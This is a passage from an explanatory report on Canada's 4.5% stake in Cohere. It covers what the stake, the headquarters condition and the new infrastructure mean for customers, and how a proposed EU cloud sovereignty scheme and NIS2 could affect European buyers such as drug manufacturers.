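The round mostly affects who owns Cohere. It gives Canadian and German investors a larger share of the company. But *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) cites a count of more than 60 investors, and Canada's 4.5% stake doesn't give it control. The unpublished terms could matter more than the size of the stake, for example if they let the government block a sale.

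The condition on incorporation and headquarters also keeps Cohere under Canadian law. Customers that chose Cohere because it was Canadian would have less reason to fear that the company might later become American.

The new computing infrastructure could affect where data sits and who runs the computers, but only for customers that use a service Cohere hosts in Canada. If Cohere uses it mainly to train models, it won't affect customers' data. Schwarz has a cloud business in Germany, so it could host Cohere's models for European customers that don't want to run their own servers. The jobs don't affect any of the four meanings.

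None of this changes much for a drug company that runs North on its own servers. GSK's data would be in the same place, under the same laws, whether Canada owned 4.5% of Cohere or none of it. The company might still find the money reassuring, because a supplier with billions of dollars and a government among its shareholders is less likely to go out of business during a ten-year contract.

For European customers, the condition on headquarters could even be a disadvantage. Under the proposed EU law, a Canadian-controlled provider couldn't reach level 4, and could reach level 3 only if the Commission approved Canada. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, lists the requirements for approval, including adequate data protection, an open market for EU providers and no power to make a provider disrupt its service. Cohere's planned second headquarters in Berlin probably wouldn't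 exempt it from these limits, since its existing shareholders are to own about 90% of the company after the merger with Aleph Alpha.

The levels are for public bodies, but the proposal would also let private "essential entities" make similar assessments of their cloud providers. The Commission could later require some industries to do so. Large drug manufacturers are generally essential entities under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law. A manufacturer that ran Cohere's software on its own servers might avoid such an assessment, because it wouldn't be buying a cloud service.
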